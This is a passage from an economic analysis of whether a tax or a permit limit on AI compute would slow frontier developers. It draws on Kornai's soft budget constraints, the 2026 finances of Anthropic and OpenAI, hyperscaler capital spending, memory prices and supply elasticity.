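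Companies will also press for more permits, and they will press harder when permits are more valuable. The European Union issued too many when it opened its carbon market in 2005, and the price crashed. If the government in the example had issued 110 million permits to developers who wanted 100 million chip-hours, the permits would have been worthless and the limit would have had no effect. Even a tax that is too low costs developers something. European regulators later tightened their limit, and Christoph puts the fall in covered emissions at about 47 percent, but a government may not have years to correct a limit on frontier AI.

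Taxes attract lobbying as well. Weitzman suggests that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, the prices may be easier to adjust but also more exposed to special interests. *Prices versus quantities*, a later book chapter, reports that political and administrative needs have produced variants that blur the distinction between taxes and limits. For example, if a government promises to sell unlimited extra permits at $10, its limit in effect becomes a $10 tax once the permit price reaches $10.

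Much of the disagreement between the four views is about facts. If investors will pay any bill, a tax will not slow developers, but a limit might. If the money can run short, or if developers buy less when computing becomes more expensive, a tax could slow them too. Whether developers should be allowed to pay the tax and carry on depends on how much harm each chip-hour does and how much of a developer's gain comes at its rivals' expense. The choice between a tax and a limit depends on how steeply that harm rises as computing use grows, and on how well anyone can predict what developers will buy. Nobody has measured the harm, but there are records of what investors have paid, what developers have bought, and how hospitals, state firms and sports clubs have responded when their costs rose.

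## Whether investors will keep covering the cost

In socialist Hungary, a state factory that lost money rarely closed. Its ministry would subsidize it, forgive some of its taxes, arrange a loan that nobody expected it to repay, or let it raise prices. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described these rescues in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) and called the result a soft budget constraint. The factory had an official spending limit, but its managers had learned to expect a rescue if they exceeded it.

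Kornai cared more about what managers expected than about any single rescue, because a surprise bailout cannot change what a manager has already bought. A manager who counts on being rescued has little reason to worry about the price of steel, and gains more from lobbying the ministry than from using less steel. Kornai found that such managers' demand for new investment was almost unlimited, because they would not bear the loss if a project failed.

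If frontier developers expect their funders to cover any bill, a compute tax will have little effect on them, as the formula for a refilled budget implies. Kornai's list of rescues also includes tax exemptions, which don't require an investor. A government that taxed compute but exempted the developers it considered vital to national security would itself be softening their budget constraint.

### Why an investor pays for a project it regrets

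A ministry had political reasons to save a factory, such as protecting its jobs. Investors want a return, but Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in a 1995 paper that funders who care only about money can also end up rescuing bad projects.

Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into a new model. A year later the developer has spent it all and needs another $10 billion of compute to finish a model that will bring in only $12 billion. Nobody would have paid $20 billion for that at the start. But the first $10 billion can't be recovered, and another $10 billion now brings in $12 billion, so the investor pays. A developer that expects this has less reason to be careful with the first $10 billion.

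A high enough tax can stop an investor from continuing to fund a project. With a 25 percent tax on compute, finishing costs $12.5 billion and the investor refuses to pay. With a 10 percent tax, finishing costs $11 billion and the investor covers the whole tax. A private investor will therefore pay no more to finish than the return it still hopes for. A ministry might have paid the $12.5 billion anyway to keep the factory open.

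Investors will cover much higher costs if they hope the developer will dominate its market. A one-in-ten chance of owning a company worth $5 trillion is worth $500 billion to investors who can bear the risk, so a few billion dollars of tax hardly matters. If they come to think the chance is one in a hundred, it is worth $50 billion. They can stop the developer by declining to invest in the next round, without demanding their money back.

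Investors also tend to pay in advance, by buying shares, while the ministry covered the factory's losses afterwards. That makes investors' money more like an unconditional gift than a refund of the tax, so the developer still has some reason to economise on compute.

### Anthropic's net loss and its cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026, yet it took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. The table shows the 2026 results in billions of dollars.

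| | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |
| Cash generated | 3.9 | about 2.7 | 6.6 |

(The third-quarter cash figure is the nine-month figure less the first-half one, and assumes that both measure the same thing.)

Most of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Suppose a lender pays $1 billion for notes that convert into $1 billion of shares, and the shares then rise fivefold. The company now owes shares worth $5 billion and has to record the extra $4 billion as a loss. A rise in Anthropic's valuation therefore adds to its reported net loss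 without using any of its cash.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that such adjustments made up $94.3 billion of the nine-month net loss. They do not affect whether Anthropic could pay a tax.

The operating loss reflects what the business costs to run. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company, which named two main costs. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. It also took a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which involved no cash. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

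So far, customers have covered most of Anthropic's costs, and investors' money has largely gone unspent. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised by late October and $131 billion still on hand. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line.

Investors were also keen to put more money into Anthropic. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 17 November, it offered the public 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Days later, the company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven technology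 companies that bought shares privately (Anthropic, 2026).

Investors also showed some doubt. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). The shares fell 8.5 percent on the second day of trading, amid a wider sell-off of technology stocks over the cost of AI data centres. But by 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). These figures show little sign of a financial limit on Anthropic.

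Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if the company bought enough compute for revenue of $1 trillion a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Kornai judged whether a firm faces a real budget limit by whether its managers expect a rescue, and Amodei evidently did not expect one.

That caution is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has signed since. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and data centres, with some payments running to 2045. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and that alone may explain the commitments, since a profit-seeking firm with sales growing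 that fast would also have bought a great deal of compute.

### OpenAI's investors hesitate

OpenAI looks more like one of Kornai's factories, because it has lost money every year and funders have kept it going. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Documents that OpenAI showed investors in the summer of 2025 projected losses every year through 2028, when the operating loss would reach about $74 billion, and profits by 2030. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, calls the plan a bet on dominance. Investors still put in more money, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion.

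OpenAI's operating agreement had given investors an older, stronger warning. It said that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the company might never make a profit. No tax would have put off investors who took this literally, since a donor expects nothing back, but OpenAI's investors did not act like donors. The early ones could earn up to 100 times their money, and later ones asked for better terms. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion round in 2025, it reserved the right to put in $10 billion less if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October.

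During 2026 the losses grew. Reports disagree about their size, as the table shows in billions of dollars.

| Operating loss | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lower figures | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Higher figures | 12.3 | 13.5 |

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the lower figures. The higher ones come from *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) for the second quarter and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) for the third. The figures differ by $2.2 billion in one quarter and $2.6 billion in the other. The lower pair may leave out a cost such as pay in shares, but none of the articles explains the difference. By either figure, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of its roughly $10 billion in third-quarter sales.

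By the autumn, OpenAI's investors had become harder to persuade. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, collects reports from early December on the company's finances. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November had raised about $11 billion, enough for about three months at the 2026 rate. Annualised revenue had stayed at around $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast.

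The losses themselves probably didn't change investors' minds, since investors had accepted far larger losses on paper a year earlier. But a new model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed customers, and Anthropic was selling 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. If investors' willingness to cover losses depends on their hopes for a company, it should fall when those hopes do. OpenAI's budget constraint was soft in March and much harder in November, so a compute tax that did nothing in March might have forced cuts in November.

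OpenAI has acted as though there is a limit to what investors will fund. It started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called advertising a last resort. In November 2025 it spoke of $1.4 trillion in computing deals over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle, the software company that builds data centres for it, had dropped plans to expand their flagship site in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle disputed the reporting.

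Even so, OpenAI's promises to buy compute have apparently grown. 张 put its binding commitments up to 2030 at about $665 billion in August. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives $750 billion in December. If the two figures measure the same thing, OpenAI added about $85 billion of commitments while its investors were losing patience. Altman had given his reasons in 2025, writing that too little computing power was a bigger and likelier risk to OpenAI than too much.

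### Cloud companies, lenders and suppliers

Google and Meta pay for AI themselves, so the relevant figure is free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. In 2025 it held steady at about $73 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but fell from $52 billion to $44 billion at Meta and from $38 billion to $11 billion at Amazon, which builds data centres for Anthropic and others. That left Amazon in particular with little cash to absorb a tax without borrowing.

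The strongest of them could borrow easily. On 29 October 2025 Meta told investors that its spending would grow considerably in the following year. The next day its shares fell 11 percent, and it offered $30 billion of bonds and reportedly received orders for about $125 billion. A lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares, but it does not reduce Meta's cash. Because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, shareholders who disliked the plan could only sell.

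Oracle had less financial leeway. In December 2025 the cost of insuring its debt against default reached its highest level since 2009. The investment firm Blue Owl, which had backed earlier Oracle projects, declined to fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan planned for OpenAI. Oracle said the project was going ahead with a different investor. One investor's refusal doesn't limit a developer if another is ready to provide the money, so financing costs are a better measure of the constraint than any single cancelled deal.

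Competition may explain why so many were waiting. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that a company with no rivals in AI would see how its first data centres performed before building more. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot wait, because each time one of them builds, the others have to follow. On this account, overbuilding can be a rational defence, since only companies that can survive large write-offs can compete. Sequoia is an interested party, having helped to lead Anthropic's May funding round, and its essay welcomes overbuilding as a subsidy for start-ups. But if much of the spending is defensive, a tax on all three companies should slow them, as it does the rivals in Tullock's contest.

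Suppliers have a special reason to cover a developer's costs, because its spending on computing brings them sales. Seven companies bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares privately: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. All of them sell chips or computing, or make parts for companies that do. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic money as it delivers computing capacity, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more.

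Suppose a supplier makes $1.40 of profit on each $2 of compute. If it would lose the sale because of a $0.50 tax, it is better off paying the tax itself and keeping $0.90. An ordinary investor makes no such profit from the developer's purchases. Suppliers are therefore the private funders most likely to behave like Kornai's ministries, though only while they have spare capacity. When other buyers are waiting for the same chips, as they were in 2026, a supplier loses little if one developer drops out.

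### Fried and Reiter on investors and guardians

Investors' patience matters more if they can overrule the people who protect a company's mission. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these people tend to lose to investors and to damage their own cause in the process. Gioino (2026) explains the argument, with comments from Fried, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

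When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

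Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, after which the board members most concerned about safety left. They considered Anthropic's arrangement better because a large enough majority of its investors could abolish the trust that elects most of its directors. Gioino reports that Fried expected the guardians to give way if investors strongly objected to their plans.

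Fried spoke in June, before Anthropic published the terms of its share sale. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, outside shareholders have lost most of the power that Fried thought would restrain the guardians. The theory is also based on only three companies, two of which have been through a crisis. At OpenAI, one of those two, employees did as much as investors to defeat the guardians.

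Fried's comments on OpenAI suggest that investors can influence a developer without using votes. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to change the agreement that protects its mission, should its structure make a share sale difficult. Investors can press for such changes when a developer needs their money soon, as OpenAI does. Anthropic, after November, can ignore such pressure for some time, and could use that freedom to pay a tax or to slow down.

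### What a 25 percent tax would add to Anthropic's bill

Suppose the American government taxed spending on compute at 25 percent, the same rate as the $0.50 tax on a $2 chip-hour, and Anthropic still bought all the compute it had planned to. Its tax bill would depend on which spending the tax covered.

| Spending on compute | Amount | Tax at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, doubled to give a year | $17.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
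| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | $112.9 billion |

The first row uses the $8.945 billion expense reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure is already out of date, because the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute alone in the following quarter. The commitments come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and their total is slightly higher than the $895 billion of a week earlier. They include a little spending on things other than compute, so the lower rows somewhat overstate the tax.

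A $17.7 billion tax bill is twice the cash that Anthropic's operations would generate in a year at the 2026 pace. Revenue from customers could not cover it alone without much more growth. At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion. That is $2.9 billion less than the compute bill before the tax and $20.6 billion less than the compute bill with the tax included, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff.

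Investors' money easily covers the gap. The $146.6 billion available in September and the $117.6 billion from the two November share sales total $264.2 billion, and one year's tax is less than 7 percent of that. A developer in this position can pay the tax and carry on, as the sceptics predict, without asking anyone for help.

If every contract goes ahead, the tax comes to $112.9 billion over the four years to the end of 2030. That is almost as much as Anthropic raised from its share offering, the largest in history, and the private sale alongside it. Anthropic needs that money for the data centres themselves. Unless its revenue grew fast enough to cover the tax, it would have to raise a similar sum again, from investors who would know that their money was going to pay the tax.

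Long contracts also delay any response to the tax. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Once a developer is committed to paying the $2 for a chip-hour, leaving the chip idle saves only the $0.50 tax, so it will use every hour worth more than 50 cents to it. The tax is meant to eliminate uses worth between $2.00 and $2.50 an hour, but these will continue until the contract ends unless the developer can transfer the capacity to someone else. If the tax applied to the rental payment rather than to use, leaving the chip idle would save nothing. Some of the commitments could shrink sooner. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part that depends on conditions or that one side can terminate at $213.8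 billion.

The tax would affect OpenAI much earlier. On commitments of $750 billion it would owe $187.5 billion by 2030, more than nine times the $20 billion funding round it was struggling to fill in December. Investors who hesitate to put that much into chips and staff are unlikely to provide several times as much to pay a tax, so OpenAI would probably have to cut its commitments. The industry as a whole might not use less compute, because a richer rival might take over what OpenAI gave up. When the talks over Abilene broke down, Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering the site.

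## What developers did when computing became more expensive

No frontier developer has yet had to pay a tax meant to slow it down. But in 2026 a shortage of memory chips raised the cost of computers for AI data centres. The companies that buy those computers faced much the same choices as they would under a compute tax.

They certainly paid more. Whether they also bought less than they would have at the old prices is much harder to tell.

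### Capital spending from 2023 to 2027

Four companies build most of the computing capacity. Google and Meta are frontier developers, while Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their capacity to others, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the four companies' capital spending in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
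| Google | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Total | 141 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 | 985 |

The figures up to 2025 and the estimates for 2027 come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which draws on company filings and statements. The forecasts for 2026 are the companies' own from October, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's spending includes warehouses. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June, which exaggerates its jump in 2026.

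In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. None has given a number for 2027, but Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* projects that spending will then level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

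### Why rising spending does not prove insensitivity

The revenue that buyers expected was rising at the same time, so these totals don't show that price hardly matters to them. In the third quarter, sales grew by 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 103 percent at Google's, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years.

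Take the developer that buys 100 million chip-hours a month at $2 and has an elasticity of 1. Suppose better models double the value of each hour to it just as the price rises to $2.50. It now buys 160 million hours a month and spends $400 million, twice as much as before. It would have bought 200 million hours at the old price, so the increase cut its purchases by a fifth, but its accounts show only that spending rose.

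Even if expected revenue had not changed, a buyer with an elasticity of 1 would have kept spending as much as before. Total spending falls only if the elasticity is above 1, and Zwick and Mahon cite a range of 0.5 to 1.

Contracts slow the response as well, and at the end of September Google had promised $924 billion of future purchases.

### The memory shortage

Server DRAM, the working memory of a data-centre computer, rose in price by 64 percent in the second half of 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast a further rise of about 270 percent during 2026, which would take the price to six times its mid-2025 level. Solid-state storage for data centres would cost four and a half times as much. Most of the DRAM increase came early in the year. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that the contract price nearly doubled in the first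 quarter, rose by more than half in the second, and rose by 13 to 18 percent in the third.

By contrast, the contract price of the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, stayed flat through 2026. The 2026 price shock therefore raised the cost of the rest of the server more than that of the AI chip. TrendForce expects high-bandwidth memory prices to rise by 70 to 140 percent in 2027, which may be a harder test of how sensitive developers are to price.

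Estimates of memory's share of total spending differ widely. TrendForce puts memory and storage at 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. Digital Today reports that SemiAnalysis puts memory at about 30 percent, up from 8 percent in 2023 and 2024.

The price increase reached every competitor, as a tax on all compute would. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that it was affecting everybody about equally, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2026 Microsoft Corp Earnings Call*. Unlike a tax, the increase resulted partly from the buyers' own rush for servers. It also gave buyers a reason to stock up early if they expected memory to cost more the next year. A government that announced a compute tax a year ahead would cause the same rush.

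### Microsoft's extra $25 billion

In April Microsoft (2026) told investors that it expected to invest about $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. The same equipment would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so the increase was about 15 percent, comparable to a tax of 30 cents on a $2 chip-hour.

Suppose Microsoft had planned to spend $165 billion before prices rose, and nothing else changed. What it did next would depend on its elasticity.

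| Price elasticity | Spending after the price rise | Equipment bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $190 billion | as planned |
| 0.5 | $177 billion | 7 percent less |
| 1 | $165 billion | 13 percent less |

On this assumption, a company that cut nothing would have a budget of exactly $190 billion. But Microsoft did not disclose what it would have bought at the old prices. If it had wanted $190 billion of equipment at those prices, a unit-elastic response would also have left its spending at $190 billion, and it would now be getting 13 percent less equipment than it wanted. The $25 billion is the part of the bill due to higher prices, and it is consistent with an elasticity of either 0 or 1.

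The figure is also surprisingly small. If memory and storage made up 47 percent of Microsoft's spending and accounted for all the inflation, the average price it paid for them had risen by only 39 percent. If they made up 30 percent, the price had risen by 78 percent. Both increases are far below TrendForce's forecast for the year. Microsoft may have bought early or under long contracts, or it may have underestimated in April how much prices would rise.

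Microsoft later lowered its $190 billion capital spending forecast to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October, but not because of high prices. The first reduction came from an accounting change. Microsoft decided that its buildings would last 25 years instead of 15, so many future leases no longer counted as capital spending. The second came from outside suppliers delivering computing capacity late. 王 notes that Microsoft had not chosen to cut back.

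Meta provides a better test because it published a budget both before and after much of the price rise. Ehsan's *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* reports that in April Meta raised its 2026 forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, citing higher component prices and additional data-centre costs. That raised the middle of the range by 8 percent. A company with unit-elastic demand would have left its budget unchanged if only prices had risen, so Meta looks fairly insensitive to price, at least over a few months. Its shares fell 9 percent the next day, and by October it had raised the bottom of the range again.

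The test is still imperfect. The additional data-centre costs may have included more construction, and Meta set its first budget after DRAM prices had already risen 64 percent. Meta may also have become more optimistic about its products between January and April.

None of this is direct evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. The closest evidence from a frontier developer without a cloud business is Anthropic's rental of expensive compute at short notice in the third quarter. The last hour of compute it rented must have been worth the high price to Anthropic, but it is unknown how many more hours it would have rented at the normal price.

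### Who bought less

The clearest cuts came from people who buy personal computers. Households have limited budgets and can't expect a new laptop to earn twice as much as the old one. In April, Microsoft expected its Windows revenue from PC makers to fall by a high-teens percentage in the next quarter, and attributed about 6 percentage points of that to a smaller PC market, as memory costs pushed up prices. Revenue fell only 5 percent, because manufacturers kept building up stocks while components became more expensive. In July, Microsoft forecast that revenue from its Windows and devices business would fall by a high-teens percentage over the following year, partly for the same reason.

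Tesla lowered its 2026 spending forecast from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, although it still spent considerably more in the first nine months than a year earlier. 王 does not link the cut to component prices, and Tesla builds cars and robots as well as AI data centres.

*AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that server makers raised prices by up to 45 percent months after customers had signed contracts, and that financial firms building data centres complained but paid. A firm with a half-finished data centre is in much the same position as the developer that has already used 4 billion of the 5 billion chip-hours it needs.

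Examples of substitution are easier to find than examples of outright cuts. Microsoft said in April that software and hardware improvements had increased the work it got from its machines by 40 percent for the models its Copilot assistant uses most. It had also installed its own Maia 200 chip, which produces over 30 percent more tokens per dollar than the newest of its other chips. If equipment costs 15 percent more but does 40 percent more work, the equipment cost of each answer falls by 18 percent. Microsoft's cost per answer therefore probably fell for those models. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a small AI tax because cheaper computing would soon outweigh it, and the same objection applies to a small rise in the price of memory.

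Microsoft might have made these improvements anyway, and they did not lead it to buy fewer machines. Hood said customers quickly took up whatever capacity the efficiency work freed. She also said newer contracts could reflect the higher hardware prices. Customers who pay more as a result may use less AI, but the reduction would appear in their records instead of Microsoft's.

TrendForce suggests that cloud companies could put less memory in each machine and still meet their targets for AI chips. If they responded to higher memory prices this way, they would not have to give up any processors, so more expensive hardware might do little to slow frontier training.

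### What buyers pay for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for its financial year to January 2025, so on average a product it sold for $4 cost it about $1 to make. Buyers have been paying Nvidia the equivalent of a 300 percent tax on production costs for years, and they have bought more every year.

That proves that they value the chips highly, but not that they ignore the price, since nobody knows how many they would buy at $1. In fact, a simple argument turns the margin into evidence of sensitivity. Let the price be *p*, the cost of making one more chip *k*, and the buyers' elasticity *e*. If Nvidia raises its price by 1 percent, it gains 1 percent of *p* on each chip it still sells. It also loses *e* percent of its sales, each of which earned it *p* − *k*. At the price that earns it the most, the gain and the loss are equal, so

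(*p* − *k*) ÷ *p* = 1 ÷ *e*.

A margin of 75 percent implies an elasticity of 1.33. If buyers ignored the price, Nvidia could have made more money by charging $5 or $50.

This number differs from the elasticity of demand for compute, because some customers who leave Nvidia buy another company's chips and do as much computing as before. Nvidia may also charge less than it could in order to keep customers for later, and the formula no longer applies when Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

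Buyers have worked hard to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own chips, partly to keep profit that would otherwise go to outside suppliers, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). Anthropic committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips to train its models, and by the spring of 2026 Amazon's chip business had annualized sales of $20 billion. Even companies that talk of AI as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity look for a cheaper supplier. But they could not avoid a tax on all compute by switching to another domestic supplier, so they would probably respond less to it than they have to Nvidia's prices.

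### What data centres do when electricity becomes dearer

Electricity is a weaker test because it is a small part of the cost of computing. S&P Global puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion. If the buildings and equipment last five years on average, that is about $5.5 billion a year before interest. Running at full power all year, the site would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $0.7 billion at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is then 11 percent of the total, so its price would have to more than triple to raise the cost of computing as much as a 25 percent compute tax.

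Electricity's share of the cost depends heavily on the capital cost, for which Wachter and Wachter cite estimates from about $12.5 billion to $40 billion a gigawatt. The share is 22 percent at the lowest estimate and 8 percent at the highest.

A short spike in electricity prices matters even less to an owner whose chips are already in place. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour. At $80 a megawatt-hour, it uses 10 cents of electricity an hour. Ignoring other running costs, the owner makes money by running it until electricity reaches about $1,540 a megawatt-hour, nearly 20 times the normal price. Most spikes would not come close to that, so a profit-seeking data centre would keep running through them.

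Some data centres reduce their power use, though usually when grid operators ask them to. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with two American utilities to cut back machine-learning work at times of high demand. In a trial in Phoenix the same year, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by a quarter for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent jobs. A tax should affect these jobs first, but postponing a job for three hours is much easier than giving it up.

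### When nobody can make more chips

In a shortage, how sellers respond to a tax matters more than how buyers do. Suppose chip owners have 100 million chip-hours a month to rent and cannot add any, and developers want exactly that many at $2 per chip-hour. The government then taxes spending on compute at 25 percent.

If the owners kept charging $2, developers would pay $2.50 and, with an elasticity of 1, would want only 80 million hours. The other 20 million hours would sit idle. Providing an hour costs the owners only about 10 cents in electricity, so they would rather cut their price than leave the machines off. They stop cutting at $1.60, when developers again pay $2 including the tax and want all 100 million hours. The owners lose 40 cents an hour to the government, and developers use as much compute as before.

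The result changes only if owners can supply fewer hours when they earn less. Let *k* now be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the owners' price rises by one percent. After the tax, developers use

100 million × 1.25^(−*ek* ÷ (*e* + *k*))

chip-hours a month. The table gives the result in millions.

| Price elasticity of demand | Fixed supply | Supply elasticity of 1 | Unlimited supply at $2 |
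|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 89.4 | 80.0 |

In the first column, price-sensitive and price-insensitive buyers end up with the same amount of compute. An official who taxed compute during a shortage and saw no change in its use would therefore learn nothing about developers' motives.

The computing market of 2026 was close to the case in this column. Microsoft expected in April to remain short of capacity through at least the end of the year, and Hood called the imbalance relatively extreme in July. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and AI-chip memory to grow by only 27 percent in 2027. DRAMeXchange reports that in the second quarter American cloud companies accumulated memory they could not use, because a shortage of ordinary processors had slowed server assembly. A company in this position buys whatever its suppliers deliver,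 regardless of its price elasticity, which further weakens the evidence from Microsoft's budget.

Sellers might not have to cut their price. Developers queued for capacity in 2026, which suggests that many would have paid well above the market price for another hour of computing and that a tax of 50 cents would not have deterred them.

But the supply of compute is less fixed than the supply of memory as a whole. TrendForce estimates that servers and AI chips will take 51 percent of DRAM output in 2026, and most of the rest goes into products such as phones and PCs. If a tax made AI servers less profitable to supply, memory makers could sell more to the PC makers they have been neglecting, or to data centres in countries without the tax. Chip owners who earn $1.60 an hour instead of $2 would also order fewer new chips, so manufacturers would build fewer factories, and the tax would reduce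 compute a few years later.

### What profits would justify the spending

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from June 2026, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter infer what companies must expect from AI from how much they spend on it. They assume that companies invest to maximise their value, which means buying equipment until the next dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. In their model, a company that expects its AI equipment to become twice as productive wants twice as much of it, so the size of an investment surge shows how much improvement managers expect.

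In 2022 the four companies and Oracle together invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that this investment merely replaced it, which gives a stock of $620 billion. If productivity then rises by a factor *g*, the companies want *g* times as much equipment. They have to replace a year's wear on the old stock, add the new equipment, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 this costs

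$620 billion × (1.75*g* − 0.75).

Actual and expected spending over those years totals $2,452 billion, which makes *g* about 2.7. If AI equipment becomes less productive than that, some of the investment loses money.

A 2.7-fold improvement is a bold expectation, but it is one that a profit-seeking company could hold while its cloud sales were growing by 39 to 103 percent a year. No sense of mission is needed to explain the total. The separate results for each company point the same way. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Google, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. If founders' convictions drove the spending, one would expect Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, to be near the top. Instead Oracle and Microsoft, which sell computing to businesses, have expanded fastest relative to their size in 2022. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence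 on these calls, found no mentions at all in Amazon's and Google's October calls. (They were talking to investors, who may prefer to hear about revenue.)

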